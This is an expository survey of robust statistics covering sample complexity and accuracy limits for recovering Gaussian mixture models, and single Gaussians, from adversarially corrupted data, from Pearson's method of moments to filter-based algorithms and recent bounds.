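# Recovering Gaussian mixture models from adversarially corrupted samples: sample complexity and known limits

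## The problem, the adversary and what counts as recovery

A Gaussian mixture model describes a population made up of several groups, each with its own bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread of measurements. Astronomers, biologists and machine-learning engineers fit such models to data that don't show which group each measurement came from. Learning a mixture means using the samples to recover the groups or, failing that, the distribution of the whole population. In the robust version of the problem, a fraction ε of the samples is bad, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The theory assumes that an adversary who knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm chose their values to do as much damage as possible.

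### The mixture, and a distance between distributions

A k-GMM is a mixture of k Gaussians in d dimensions. Component i has a weight w_i, a mean μ_i, and a d × d covariance matrix Σ_i that sets its spread and orientation. The weights add up to 1. Each sample comes from choosing component i with probability w_i and then drawing a point from that component's Gaussian.

For a small example, let d = 2 and k = 2. The first component is round, with variance 1 in every direction, and is centered at (0, 0) with weight 0.7. The second is twice as tall as it is wide and is centered at (4, 0) with weight 0.3. A thousand samples would show about 700 points in a disc and 300 in an upright ellipse to its right, with a little overlap. Eleven numbers describe this mixture: one free weight, four coordinates of means and six covariance entries. A two-component mixture in 100 dimensions requires 10,301 numbers.

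The quality of an estimate is usually measured by the total variation (TV) distance between the estimated and true distributions. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) describes TV distance as the largest difference, over all tests that a sample can pass or fail, between the two distributions' probabilities of passing. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two Gaussians with the same covariance there is an exact formula, which *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) quotes from earlier work. In one dimension, the distance is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within half the gap between the means of 0, where the gap is measured in standard deviations. Two Gaussians of variance 1 are therefore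 at TV distance 0.38 when their means are 1 apart, 0.68 when they are 2 apart, and 0.95 when they are 4 apart.

If two distributions are at TV distance t, we can generate pairs of samples, one from each distribution, that differ with probability t. An adversary who can alter a fraction t of the data can therefore turn samples from one distribution into samples from the other, and most impossibility arguments under corruption rely on this fact.

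Total variation (TV) distance also determines when clustering can work, as Moitra (2015) explains in *Gaussian Mixture Models*. If two components are at TV distance 1/2, one can generate half of the samples without deciding which component they belong to, so no procedure can label them correctly, even one that is given the true mixture. A mixture is separated, or clusterable, when its components overlap so little that most samples have an identifiable source. Without separation, the parameters may still be learnable.

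### Three adversaries

The mildest of the standard adversaries, which goes back to Peter Huber in 1964, can only add outliers. If the true distribution is X, Huber's adversary picks a noise distribution N before any samples are drawn, and the data then come from (1 − ε)X + εN.

Under TV contamination, the adversary replaces X with any distribution within TV distance ε of it. As *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) explains, this means moving up to ε of the probability mass from one place to another, so the adversary can remove good data as well as add bad data. The adversary still chooses the distribution before the samples are drawn.

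Strong contamination drops that last restriction. In the definition by Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, n samples are drawn from X, the adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points, and the algorithm receives the result. This model fits data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake records in a training set to spoil anything trained on it.

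Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that any algorithm that withstands TV contamination can also withstand strong contamination, where the adversary sees the samples first. The algorithm draws a larger sample and runs on a random subsample of it. The adversary gains little from inspecting the points because it does not know which ones will be in the subsample. The paper's bound on the size of the larger sample is of order n⁴, times a factor that depends on the precision of the data.

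Some increase in the sample count is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), by Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, studies how to decide whether a Gaussian's mean is zero or far from it. Some versions of this task can be solved with n samples if the adversary adds outliers without seeing the data, but take about n^(4/3) samples if the adversary sees the data first. So a theorem for one model carries over to the other if all that matters is whether the sample count is polynomial, but the exact exponent may change. For example, *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (2021), by Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues, states its theorems for TV contamination and extends them to strong contamination provided the algorithm gets two independent batches of corrupted samples.

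### Three things one might mean by recovery

*Learning GMMs with Nearly Optimal Robustness Guarantees* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) distinguishes three goals. Parameter recovery requires each estimated Gaussian, up to reordering, to be close in TV distance to the corresponding true component and to have nearly the right weight. Proper density estimation requires only a k-GMM close to the true mixture as a whole. Improper density estimation allows any distribution close to the true mixture, even if it is not a k-GMM.

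For a single Gaussian, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) treats parameter estimation and closeness in TV distance as essentially equivalent, since two unit-covariance Gaussians whose means lie a small distance r apart are at TV distance about 0.4r. For mixtures, accurate parameters still imply a good density estimate (for two components, Moitra bounds the total error by four times the component-wise error), but a good density estimate can have very inaccurate parameters, as a short calculation shows.

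Suppose the true mixture on the line has two equally weighted components with means −0.3 and 0.3, each with variance 0.91. The components are at TV distance 0.25 from each other, but the mixture has mean 0 and variance 1, and its TV distance from a standard Gaussian is only about 0.001. An algorithm that returns the standard Gaussian (formally, two copies of it) therefore does excellent proper density estimation but misses each component by about 0.12 in TV distance. With clean data, roughly a hundred thousand samples would be enough to detect the mistake. An adversary who can alter two samples in a thousand can make it undetectable, however many samples are drawn. The problem gets worse with more components, since two k-GMMs can be within ε of each other while their components differ by roughly ε^(1/k).

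Moments distinguish the two-component mixture from the standard Gaussian. The r-th moment of a distribution on the line is the average of x^r, so the first moment is the mean and the first two together determine the variance. In d dimensions the r-th moments are the averages of all products of r coordinates. A Gaussian's moments are polynomials in its mean and variance, and a mixture's moments are weighted averages of those of its components. Equating these to averages over the sample gives polynomial equations for the unknown parameters. Karl Pearson solved such a system by hand in 1894 to fit two Gaussians to measurements of crabs. In the example above, the mixture's first three moments equal those of the standard Gaussian, but its fourth is 2.984 instead of 3.

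Moments are also easy to corrupt. One sample at 1,000 among a million ordinary ones moves the estimated fourth moment by a million. *Optimal recovery from moments and polynomial-time density estimation for Gaussian location mixtures* (Do and Dao, 2026) gives the general rule that moving mass w out to distance D changes a distribution by at most w in TV distance, but contributes wD^r to a moment of degree r. Robust algorithms therefore tend to use Hermite moments, combinations of ordinary moments that one can estimate from corrupted data without losing factors of d. Several of these algorithms handle the resulting equations with the sum-of-squares method, which turns simple proofs about polynomials into convex optimisation problems.

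Improper and proper density estimation also differ. In low dimension, placing a narrow Gaussian bump on every sample and averaging the bumps gives a good estimate of any smooth density. But with 10,000 samples the result is a mixture of 10,000 Gaussians. As Moitra remarks, it works without learning anything about the components. (In high dimension it fails anyway, because it then needs exponentially many samples.)

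The number of samples each goal needs on clean data follows this order. Li and Schmidt (2015), in *A Nearly Optimal and Agnostic Algorithm for Properly Learning a Mixture*, compare these numbers for two components in one dimension. For accuracy α, density estimation takes about 1/α² samples, whether proper or improper, while parameter recovery takes on the order of 1/α¹². The gap is larger for large k. Moitra points to pairs of k-GMMs that are within 2^(−k) of each other as distributions but are not close component by component, so parameter recovery can need at least 2^k samples. This lower bound does not apply to density estimation, which does not need to tell such pairs apart. For clean data, Do and Dao give an improper method with sample complexity and running time polynomial in d, k and 1/α, provided that all components share one spherical covariance (the same variance in every direction).

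### Samples, computing time and dimension

Recovery methods need both samples and computing time, and a method that needs little of one can need a great deal of the other. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator for the mean of a single corrupted Gaussian that checks about 2^d directions in turn and combines the answers. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, it needs on the order of d/ε² = 40,000 samples, up to a constant factor, but around 10³⁰ steps. "Sample complexity" can therefore mean either the number of samples that suffice for some method, however slow, or the number that efficient methods need, which can be far larger.

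For mixtures, "efficient" usually means polynomial time for each fixed k, and the exponent may grow with k. At d = 100, an algorithm that takes d^k steps needs 10⁴ steps for two components and 10²⁰ for ten.

A factor of d in the error matters much more under corruption than on clean data. Suppose an analysis shows that the final error is at most d times the error in some measured averages. On clean data, a final error of 0.01 in 100 dimensions then requires measuring the averages to within 0.0001, which takes only polynomially more samples. But an adversary can keep the averages wrong by about ε however many samples there are, so the same analysis guarantees only an error of at most dε. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01 this bound equals 1, which is trivial because TV distance never exceeds 1. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, therefore had to replace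 the identifiability arguments behind the clean-data algorithms, which lose polynomial factors in d, with ones that lose none.

Simple robust methods also have errors that grow with the dimension d. The median of corrupted one-dimensional data is off by about ε, which is as good as possible. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate can put every coordinate off by ε, so the estimate is off by a distance of about ε√d. At ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the estimate may be one standard deviation away from the true mean, even with unlimited samples. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024), all methods for robust mean estimation before 2016 either had an error that grew polynomially with d or took time exponential in d. Since then, the standard requirement has been that a method run in polynomial time and have an error that depends on ε,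 and for mixtures also on k, but not on d.

### Why ε must stay below the smallest weight

Full parameter recovery carries one further condition: ε has to be smaller than w_min, the weight of the lightest component.

If a population has 95% of its mass in component A and 5% in component B, an adversary with ε = 0.05 under TV contamination can move all of B's mass onto A. The data are then a sample from A alone and do not depend on B's mean, so no algorithm can find it. Diakonikolas and Kane give a simpler version of the argument, in which a distribution on the line puts probability ε on a single point, its mean, and spreads the rest so that no other value ever repeats. With clean data, an algorithm can find the mean exactly by waiting for a repeated value. The adversary can remove this information by moving the samples at that point elsewhere.

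With the same budget, an adversary can also add a fake component, and even Huber's adversary can do this. In *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) consider outliers that imitate the smallest true group at another location. Suppose 90% of the data come from a large group, 5% from a small one, and the remaining 5% are outliers imitating the small one. The data look like a mixture of three components, and nothing in them shows which of the two small ones is real. An algorithm that must return exactly two means may well leave out the true small group. A list of three means would cover both possibilities. Dmitriev and colleagues show that, in general, the list needs at least k + ε/w_min entries.

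Since w_min is at most 1/k, recovering all the components of a 20-component mixture requires ε below 5%, even when their weights are equal. Just below the threshold, the error can still be large. For well-separated components with identity covariance, the unavoidable error in the mean of component i is of order ε/w_i, because it depends on the share of bad samples among those that could pass for that component. With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02 for a component that holds half the population and 0.5 for one that holds 2%.

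Density estimation needs no such condition, because overlooking a component of weight 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the error in TV distance, no more than the fraction of samples the adversary can corrupt in the example. Bakshi and colleagues' parameter-recovery theorem sets an intermediate requirement. It allows nearly identical components to share a single estimate and exempts a set of light components whose total weight is at most a power of ε, with an exponent that depends on k.

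## Sample counts for clean data and the accuracy floor under corruption (1894 to 2015)

Pearson suspected that his crabs from Naples belonged to two species, although a histogram of their measurements had a single peak. A mixture of two Gaussians on a line has five free parameters (two means, two variances and a weight), so he computed five moments of the data, reduced the resulting equations to one polynomial of degree nine, and found its roots. Hardt and Price (2014) report in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians* that two of the roots gave valid mixtures that matched all five moments. Pearson kept the mixture whose sixth moment was closer to the observed value.

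Pearson had no proof that the sixth moment would always identify the right mixture among his candidates, and no estimate of how many crabs he needed to measure. Henry Teicher later proved that different Gaussian mixtures always have different distributions, but his proof compares densities far out in the tails, where almost no samples fall. From 1999, computer scientists obtained explicit polynomial bounds by assuming that the components were far apart. Belkin and Sinha (2010) list these assumptions in *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families*, starting with Sanjoy Dasgupta's gap between means of order √d, where d is the dimension. At d = 10,000 that is about 100 standard deviations. Later papers reduced the gap to d^(1/4), and then, for some kinds of mixture, to powers of the number of components k alone, but the required gap still grew with d or k.

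### Two components and six moments

Kalai, Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Two Arbitrary Gaussians*, removed the separation assumption for k = 2 by proving that six moments are enough. For small enough α, if two mixtures on the line have parameters that differ by at least α, and the weights and the differences between components within each mixture are also at least α, then at least one of the first six moments differs by at least α^67.

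The difference between the two mixture densities crosses zero at most six times, so some polynomial of degree six has the same sign as the difference everywhere. The polynomial's average must then differ between the two mixtures. Since that average is a weighted sum of the first six moments, at least one of those moments must differ too. The proof must also show that the densities are far enough apart to begin with, so Kalai and colleagues subtract the same variance from all four components until one of them is a narrow spike. Unless the other mixture has a matching spike, the densities clearly differ, and adding the variance back roughly preserves the difference in the moments.

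In d dimensions, the algorithm first rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1. It then picks a random direction and about d² others very close to it, and solves a one-dimensional problem along each. That many projected means and variances determine a Gaussian in d dimensions. The difficulty is matching components across directions, which the algorithm can do because the directions nearly coincide, so the projected parameters barely change from one to the next.

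The number of samples is polynomial in d, 1/α, 1/w_min and the inverse of the TV distance between the components. At α = 0.1, however, the guaranteed moment gap is only 10^(−67), and estimating the moments that precisely by averaging takes about 10^134 samples. Kalai and colleagues wanted to rule out exponential dependence on 1/α, which nobody had done even in one dimension, and they left finding the best exponent to later work.

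### Any fixed number of components

Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, note that random projection can fail with three components, because three clearly different Gaussians can look like two along almost every line, even after rescaling. Their algorithm therefore allows for recovering fewer than k groups at first. A group that contains several components is, with high probability, very thin in some direction. The algorithm finds that direction, splits the data along it, rescales each part and starts again.

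For fixed k, the number of samples needed is polynomial in d and 1/α if every weight and every TV distance between components is at least α. Moitra and Valiant describe the exponent as linear in k, while Bakshi and colleagues put it at k^Ω(k), which grows faster than any fixed power of k. If the second figure is right, their 2021 robust algorithm, which takes d^O(k) samples for a fixed accuracy, needs far fewer samples than the 2010 algorithm for clean data.

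As noted earlier, the number of samples needed must grow exponentially with k in the worst case, because some pairs of different mixtures are nearly identical in distribution. In Moitra and Valiant's pair, all weights and pairwise component distances are at least 1/k, and the two mixtures differ by more than 1/4 component by component but are within O(e^(−k/30)) of each other in TV distance. Because of the constant 30, this bound is informative only for large k. Ignoring the constant factor in the O, e^(−k/30) is 0.00005 at k = 300 but 0.67 at k = 12, which is too large to rule anything out.

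Belkin and Sinha used algebraic geometry to reach the same conclusion for fixed k in the same month. Because a mixture's moments are polynomials in its parameters, the difference between two mixtures' r-th moments is a polynomial in both sets of parameters. Hilbert's basis theorem implies that finitely many of these difference polynomials generate all the others. So for some N, any two mixtures with the same first N moments have all moments equal and must be the same mixture. A second algebraic theorem gives an approximate version of this result, with polynomial dependence on the accuracy.

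Their reduction projects onto subspaces of dimension 2k² + 2 (10 for two components, 52 for five) rather than onto lines. The argument also covers mixtures of most other familiar distributions, but it gives no explicit N or exponent.

### The twelfth power

Hardt and Price showed that, up to constant factors, σ^12 samples are necessary and sufficient to recover the means and variances of a two-component mixture on the line to a small constant error. Here σ² is the variance of the whole mixture. The result assumes that the means and variances of the two components differ by constants and that neither weight is close to 0.

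The exponent 12 comes from the sixth moment, which Pearson used to choose between two candidate mixtures. These mixtures agree in their first five moments and differ in the sixth by a constant. With n samples, the error in the r-th moment is about σ^r/√n. Detecting the difference therefore requires σ^6/√n to be below a constant, so n must be of order σ^12, or 10^12 samples at σ = 10. In relative terms, recovering the means to within ασ and the variances to within α²σ² takes α^(−12) samples.

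This many samples are needed when the components overlap heavily. If the means are at least a constant fraction of σ apart, α^(−2) samples suffice, which is as many as would be needed even if every sample were labelled with its component. Between these two cases, telling the components apart takes (σ²/D)^6 samples, where D is the larger of the squared gap between the means and the gap between the variances. Refining each parameter to relative accuracy α then multiplies this number by 1/α².

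The algorithm is close to Pearson's. Hardt and Price add a second polynomial of degree nine, which involves the sixth moment, and search for a value at which both polynomials are zero. They prove that the sum of the polynomials' squares is clearly positive away from the true value, so small errors in the moments cause only small errors in the answer.

For the lower bound they give an explicit pair of mixtures:

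- weight 0.5 on mean −1 and variance 1, with weight 0.5 on mean 1 and variance 2;
- weight 0.2968 on mean −1.2257 and variance 0.61, with weight 0.7032 on mean 0.5173 and variance 2.396.

The first five moments agree up to rounding, but the sixth moments are 203.5 and about 211. Adding σ² to all four variances is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to both mixtures. Hardt and Price prove that if two light-tailed distributions agree in their first r moments, this noise brings them within order σ^(−(2r+2)) in squared Hellinger distance. This measure of the difference between distributions is useful here because its value for n independent samples is at most n times its value for one. With r = 5 the distance is at most of order σ^(−12), so no test can tell the two mixtures apart with far fewer than σ^12 samples.

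A mixture of k Gaussians on the line has 3k − 1 free parameters. Hardt and Price use a topological theorem to show that two such mixtures can agree in 3k − 2 moments and still differ substantially in some mean or variance. Any method that recovers all the means and variances therefore needs at least σ^(6k−2) samples, up to a constant that depends on k. At k = 5 and σ = 10 this is 10^28. For k = 2 the general formula gives only σ^10, which is weaker than the bound from an explicit pair of mixtures that agree in one more moment than the parameter count guarantees. Hardt and Price prove no matching upper bound for k ≥ 3.

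How fast the sample count grows with d depends on how error is measured. If every entry of the means and covariances must be accurate on its own scale, Hardt and Price need only a factor of about log d more samples, and they prove that this factor is necessary by placing an independent hard problem in each coordinate. Their algorithm assembles the covariances from many four-dimensional subproblems, which all share one pair of coordinates where the two components visibly differ, so it can match components across subproblems. If each component must instead be accurate in TV distance, small errors in many entries add up, and their bound becomes α^(−36)d^30, up to logarithms, or α^(−12)d^6 when the two covariances are similar.

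### Why projection fails under corruption

Bakshi and colleagues observe that a single outlier can ruin the 2010 algorithms. Robust estimates of one-dimensional moments would fix this, but the projection has a more serious weakness. Components at TV distance t in d dimensions are only about t/√d apart along a random line, while projection leaves the corrupted fraction of samples at ε.

Two Gaussians with identity covariance in 10,000 dimensions whose means are 1 apart have TV distance t = 0.38. When they are projected onto a random line, their means are typically about 0.01 apart and their TV distance is about 0.004. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can make the two projected components identical. The adversary can do this once the dimension d exceeds roughly (t/ε)², which is about 1,400 in this example.

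As with other losses of factors of d, more samples help only when the data are clean. In that case, if the number of samples needed grows as the twelfth power of 1/gap, dividing the gap by √d multiplies that number by d^6.

The line through the two means preserves the whole gap between them, but finding it from corrupted data is already a high-dimensional robust estimation problem. Bakshi and colleagues also consider whether outliers might look harmless along a random line, since the adversary doesn't know which line the algorithm will pick. They see no way to use this, partly because Moitra and Valiant's algorithm needs a carefully tailored set of lines.

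That algorithm also requires the error along each line to be much smaller than the spacing between the lines, and that spacing to be much smaller than the projected gap between components. Enough clean data can make the error as small as necessary, but corruption prevents this.

Working with a few coordinates at a time, as Hardt and Price do, leads to the same ε√d error as the coordinate-wise median. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) describes this problem for a single Gaussian. To avoid it, a robust algorithm has to use all the coordinates together.

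### A floor for every method

Even with unlimited samples, corruption limits the accuracy of any algorithm when components overlap. This limit already appears in one dimension with every variance known to be 1.

Let mixture A have means −δ and δ, each with weight 1/2. Let mixture B have mean 2δ with weight 1/5 and mean −δ/2 with weight 4/5. In both mixtures, the weighted average of the means is 0 and the weighted average of their squares is δ². For B, the latter is (1/5)(4δ²) + (4/5)(δ²/4) = δ². The weighted average of their cubes is 0 for A and 1.5δ³ for B.

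To turn this into a distance between distributions, write φ for the standard Gaussian density. A Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1 has density

φ(x) · [1 + μx + μ²(x² − 1)/2 + μ³(x³ − 3x)/6 + …].

The polynomials in x are the Hermite polynomials, from which Hermite moments take their name. In a mixture, μ, μ² and μ³ become weighted averages over the components. The terms in μ and μ² are therefore the same for A and B, and the densities differ by

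(1.5δ³/6)(x³ − 3x)φ(x) = (δ³/4)(x³ − 3x)φ(x),

plus terms of order δ⁴ and smaller. The TV distance is half the area under the absolute value of this difference. The average of |x³ − 3x| under a standard Gaussian is about 1.51, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.25 × 1.51 × δ³, or about 0.19δ³.

When δ is about 0.17, this distance is small enough that an adversary who alters one sample in a thousand (ε = 0.001) can turn data from A into data from B. A then has means −0.17 and 0.17 with equal weights, and B has means −0.09 and 0.35 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Whatever an algorithm outputs, for at least one of the two mixtures it will get a mean wrong by at least δ/2, or about 0.09, and the weights wrong by at least 0.15. The adversary can do slightly better by making data from either mixture look like data from their average, which is half as far from each as they are from each other. The same ε is then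 enough for δ of about 0.22.

A million clean samples would be enough to distinguish A from B. The average of x³ − 3x is 0 for A and about 0.008 for B, and its standard error at that sample size is about 0.0024. When a fraction ε = 0.001 of the samples is corrupted, however, increasing the sample size from a million to a billion does not help.

The construction extends to k components. For any 2k points on a line, numbered from left to right, one can choose weights so that the odd-numbered points and the even-numbered points form two distributions with the same first 2k − 2 moments. (The pair above uses −δ, −δ/2, δ and 2δ.) If the points are spaced by about δ, the densities of the two resulting k-GMMs differ by a term of order δ^(2k−1). Corruption of ε therefore hides differences in the means of order ε^(1/(2k−1)), times a constant that depends on k. Halving the hidden difference requires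 reducing ε by a factor of 8 for two components and 512 for five.

Unknown variances raise the accuracy floor. In Hardt and Price's pair of mixtures, component means that differ by δ, relative to the spread of the whole population, give a TV distance of only about δ^6. Adding 6.5 to every variance gives the whole population a standard deviation of 3 and makes the TV distance about 0.0001. Altering one sample in ten thousand is then enough to confuse equal weights with a 30–70 split. For general k, Hardt and Price match 3k − 2 moments, which gives a TV distance of order δ^(3k−1) between mixtures that differ by order δ in some mean or order δ² in some variance.

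These are all cases of a limit that Liu and Moitra state for mixtures in general. When an adversary corrupts an ε fraction of the samples, no method can guarantee learning the components to accuracy better than ε^(O(1/k)), so the error can be large even when few samples are corrupted. For k = 10, the known-variance construction gives ε^(1/19), which is 0.48 at ε = 10^(−6), ignoring constant factors.

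The accuracy floor comes from mixtures whose components are close together, and it applies only to recovering those components. A and B are almost the same distribution, so algorithms that estimate only the overall distribution can avoid the floor.

### Sharper counts since 2025

The same pairs also give lower bounds for clean data. Telling apart two such mixtures at TV distance t takes about 1/t² clean samples, so a distance of δ^(2k−1) corresponds to δ^(−(4k−2)) samples. *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (2018) and *Optimal estimation of high-dimensional location Gaussian mixtures* (2020) establish that this is the number of samples needed on the line when the variance is known. Accuracy α here is the average distance the estimated weights would have to move to sit on the true means. In d dimensions, finding the low-dimensional subspace that contains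 the means takes an additional d/α⁴ samples.

The corresponding question for an unknown covariance shared by all components was open until November 2026. In *Sharp Dimension-Dependent Rates for Gaussian Mixtures with an Unknown Common Covariance*, Bui (2026) proves that the required number of samples is d/α^(4k), with no condition on separation or on w_min. Dimension now multiplies the whole expression instead of only the mild term. The table lists these counts alongside the differences that corruption can hide according to the moment-matching argument, for means within a fixed distance of the origin. Entries omit constants that depend on k.

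| Covariances | Clean samples for accuracy α | Difference in means that corruption ε can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Known | d/α⁴ + α^(−(4k−2)) | ε^(1/(2k−1)) |
| Unknown, shared by all components | d/α^(4k) | ε^(1/(2k)) |
| Unknown, different for each component (k = 2, d = 1) | α^(−12) | ε^(1/6) |

When k = 2, Bui's hard example has means tu and −tu for some unit vector u, with the noise variance along u reduced by t² so that the mixture as a whole has the same variance in every direction. The first and second moments then don't depend on u, and the lowest moment that does is the fourth. The earlier mixture with means ±0.3 and variance 0.91 is the one-dimensional case with t = 0.3. The factor of d arises because u could lie in exponentially many directions in d dimensions.

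Suppose d grows in proportion to √n. For k = 2, halving the error then takes 256 times as many samples if the covariance is known, and 65,536 times as many if it isn't. Bui's estimator ignores computing time. (For known covariance, density estimation needs only about d/α² samples, and He and Cheng (2026), in *Sharp proper estimation of fixed-component Gaussian location mixtures in polynomial time*, achieve this efficiently for fixed k.)

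Even counting the components takes many samples. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation for Multidimensional Gaussian Mixture Models*, consider mixtures with a known common covariance whose means are at least Δ apart. They prove that distinguishing k components from k − 1 takes at least Δ^(−(4k−4)) samples. Their method, which uses the Fourier transform of the data, needs Δ^(−(8k−8)), so the exponent is known only to within a factor of two.

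An adversary can also hide a component. For k = 2 and known variance 1, an equally weighted mixture with means ±δ is about 0.24δ² from a single Gaussian in TV distance. An adversary with ε = 0.001 can make two components look like one when their means are up to 0.13 apart. If the variance is unknown, this distance rises to about 0.6, as in the example with means ±0.3.

Most mixtures are easier than these worst cases, and two recent papers quantify the difference. In *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) analyse maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, for mixtures with known covariance. When all k means lie in one tight cluster with gaps of about Δ, their bound corresponds to d/(w_min² Δ^(4k−2) α²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. If the means form several tight clusters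 far from one another, the size of the largest cluster replaces k in the exponent. For six components with gaps of 0.5, the Δ term multiplies the sample count by about 4 million if they form a single cluster and by 64 if they form three distant pairs.

The factor of w_min disappears if one fits more components than the mixture has, but the error then shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

*Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Aryan, 2025) goes further for a narrower class, mixtures with equal weights and every variance equal to 1. For each mean, Aryan multiplies its distances to all the others. If P is the smallest of these products, about 1/(α²P²) samples, times a factor that grows quickly with k, are enough. When the gaps are of size α, the sample count scales as α^(−4) for isolated pairs of means and α^(−6) for isolated triples, however many there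 are. In the worst case it scales as α^(−2k), with an exponent roughly half that for unknown weights.

Knowing the weights also rules out the pair A and B above, but an accuracy floor remains. Two different sets of k equally weighted means can still agree in their first k − 1 moments, so corruption can hide differences of order ε^(1/k).

For components with different variances, Aryan conjectures a lower bound based on a similar product, in which the square root of a covariance gap can replace a gap between means. At k = 2 this bound is weaker than the one Hardt and Price proved, giving α^(−8) instead of α^(−12) when the accuracy is comparable to the gap. Aryan also asks whether α^(−6k) samples are enough to recover any k-GMM on the line. That would match Hardt and Price's count at k = 2 and come within a factor of α^(−2) of their lower bound for every larger k.

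## Estimating one Gaussian from corrupted samples (2016 to 2018)

With a single Gaussian, there are no other components to confuse it with, and the smallest achievable error drops to order ε in any dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) show in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* why the error can't be lower. When the covariance is the identity, an adversary who only adds outliers can make two Gaussians with means 2ε apart look the same, so any estimate is off by at least ε for one of them. Until 2016, no fast method came close to this error when d was large.

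### Medians in many dimensions

The Tukey median extends the ordinary median to d dimensions by finding a point near the middle of the data along every line. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, note that its error is of order ε with about d/ε² samples, no more than are needed with clean data. But the best known algorithms to compute it take time exponential in d. Rejecting a bad candidate requires finding a line along which it is off-center, and a random line is almost never one of these.

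The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, is easy to compute but loses accuracy as the dimension d grows. The unit vectors from the geometric median toward the samples sum to zero. Suppose a fraction ε of the samples are outliers, all far away in the same direction. Clean samples are typically about √d from the true mean, so moving the estimate by t tilts each of their unit vectors by only about t/√d. The estimate therefore has to move about ε√d from the true mean to balance the outliers.

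Deleting distant points fails for a related reason. Since clean samples are already about √d from the mean, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* points out that one can't identify outliers individually, even when together they move the mean a long way. An adversary can put all of them at distance √d in one direction, which shifts the average by ε√d. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.6 standard deviations. The 2016 algorithm described next achieves an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which would be about 0.09 here, ignoring constants.

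### The filter

No single outlier in this example stands out, but together they raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 48. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* uses this effect in an algorithm called the filter. Displacing a fraction ε of the samples by a distance r moves the mean by εr and raises the variance in that direction by about εr². So if the variance is too high by λ, the displaced samples have moved the mean by at most about √(ελ).

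For a Gaussian with unknown mean and identity covariance, the filter works as follows:

1. Delete samples that are much farther than √d from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining samples.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project the samples onto that direction and find a distance T from the mean beyond which there are far more samples than a Gaussian would produce. The test is whether their share exceeds 8e^(−T²/2), plus small allowances for sampling error and for the error in the current mean.
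5. Delete the samples beyond T and go back to step 2.

Clean samples beyond T make up at most about 2e^(−T²/2) of the data, so at least about three quarters of the samples deleted in step 5 are bad. The filter can therefore delete some clean data in every round and still make progress.

A suitable T must exist whenever the algorithm reaches step 4. If the tails were close to Gaussian at every distance, a fraction ε of outliers could lie not much farther than about √(2 log(1/ε)) from the mean. They would add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, and the algorithm would have stopped at step 3. When it does stop there, substituting λ = ε log(1/ε) into √(ελ) gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε).

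This guarantee holds under strong contamination and requires d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is 400,000 samples, about as many as are needed to estimate the mean to within ε without an adversary. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to d, and Diakonikolas and Kane give a total running time of about nd² for n samples.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that the filter also works when the clean distribution is only known to have bounded variance in every direction, and reports runs in hundreds of dimensions. The error is then of order √ε, or 0.22 at ε = 0.05. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, give an example showing that this order cannot be improved. A variable that equals 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise has mean √ε and variance below 1, and an adversary can erase every nonzero value.

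### Halving the dimension

Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found a different algorithm. It gives less weight to samples far from the coordinate-wise median, computes the weighted covariance, and divides the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It uses the sample mean in the low-variance half and repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median.

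The down-weighting limits the total variance that outliers can add across all d directions to about εd. Outliers could cause a large shift of the mean in the low-variance half only by adding even more variance in all d/2 directions of the other half, which would exceed this limit. Each round therefore contributes an error of order ε. The rounds cover perpendicular directions, so their squared errors add, and log₂ d rounds give a total error of order ε√log d.

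At d = 1,000 there are about ten rounds, and ε√log d is 0.13 for ε = 0.05. Raising d to a million multiplies ε√log d by only 1.4. Lai and colleagues also cover the wider class of distributions with bounded fourth moments, but with a larger error. Their MATLAB code took a couple of seconds on 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions.

### Unknown covariance

Estimating a covariance accurately enough for TV distance requires measuring errors relative to the true covariance. If we rescale space so that the true covariance becomes the identity, the error is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the rescaled estimate minus the identity. When this error is small, it bounds the TV distance between the centered Gaussians with the true and estimated covariances, up to a constant.

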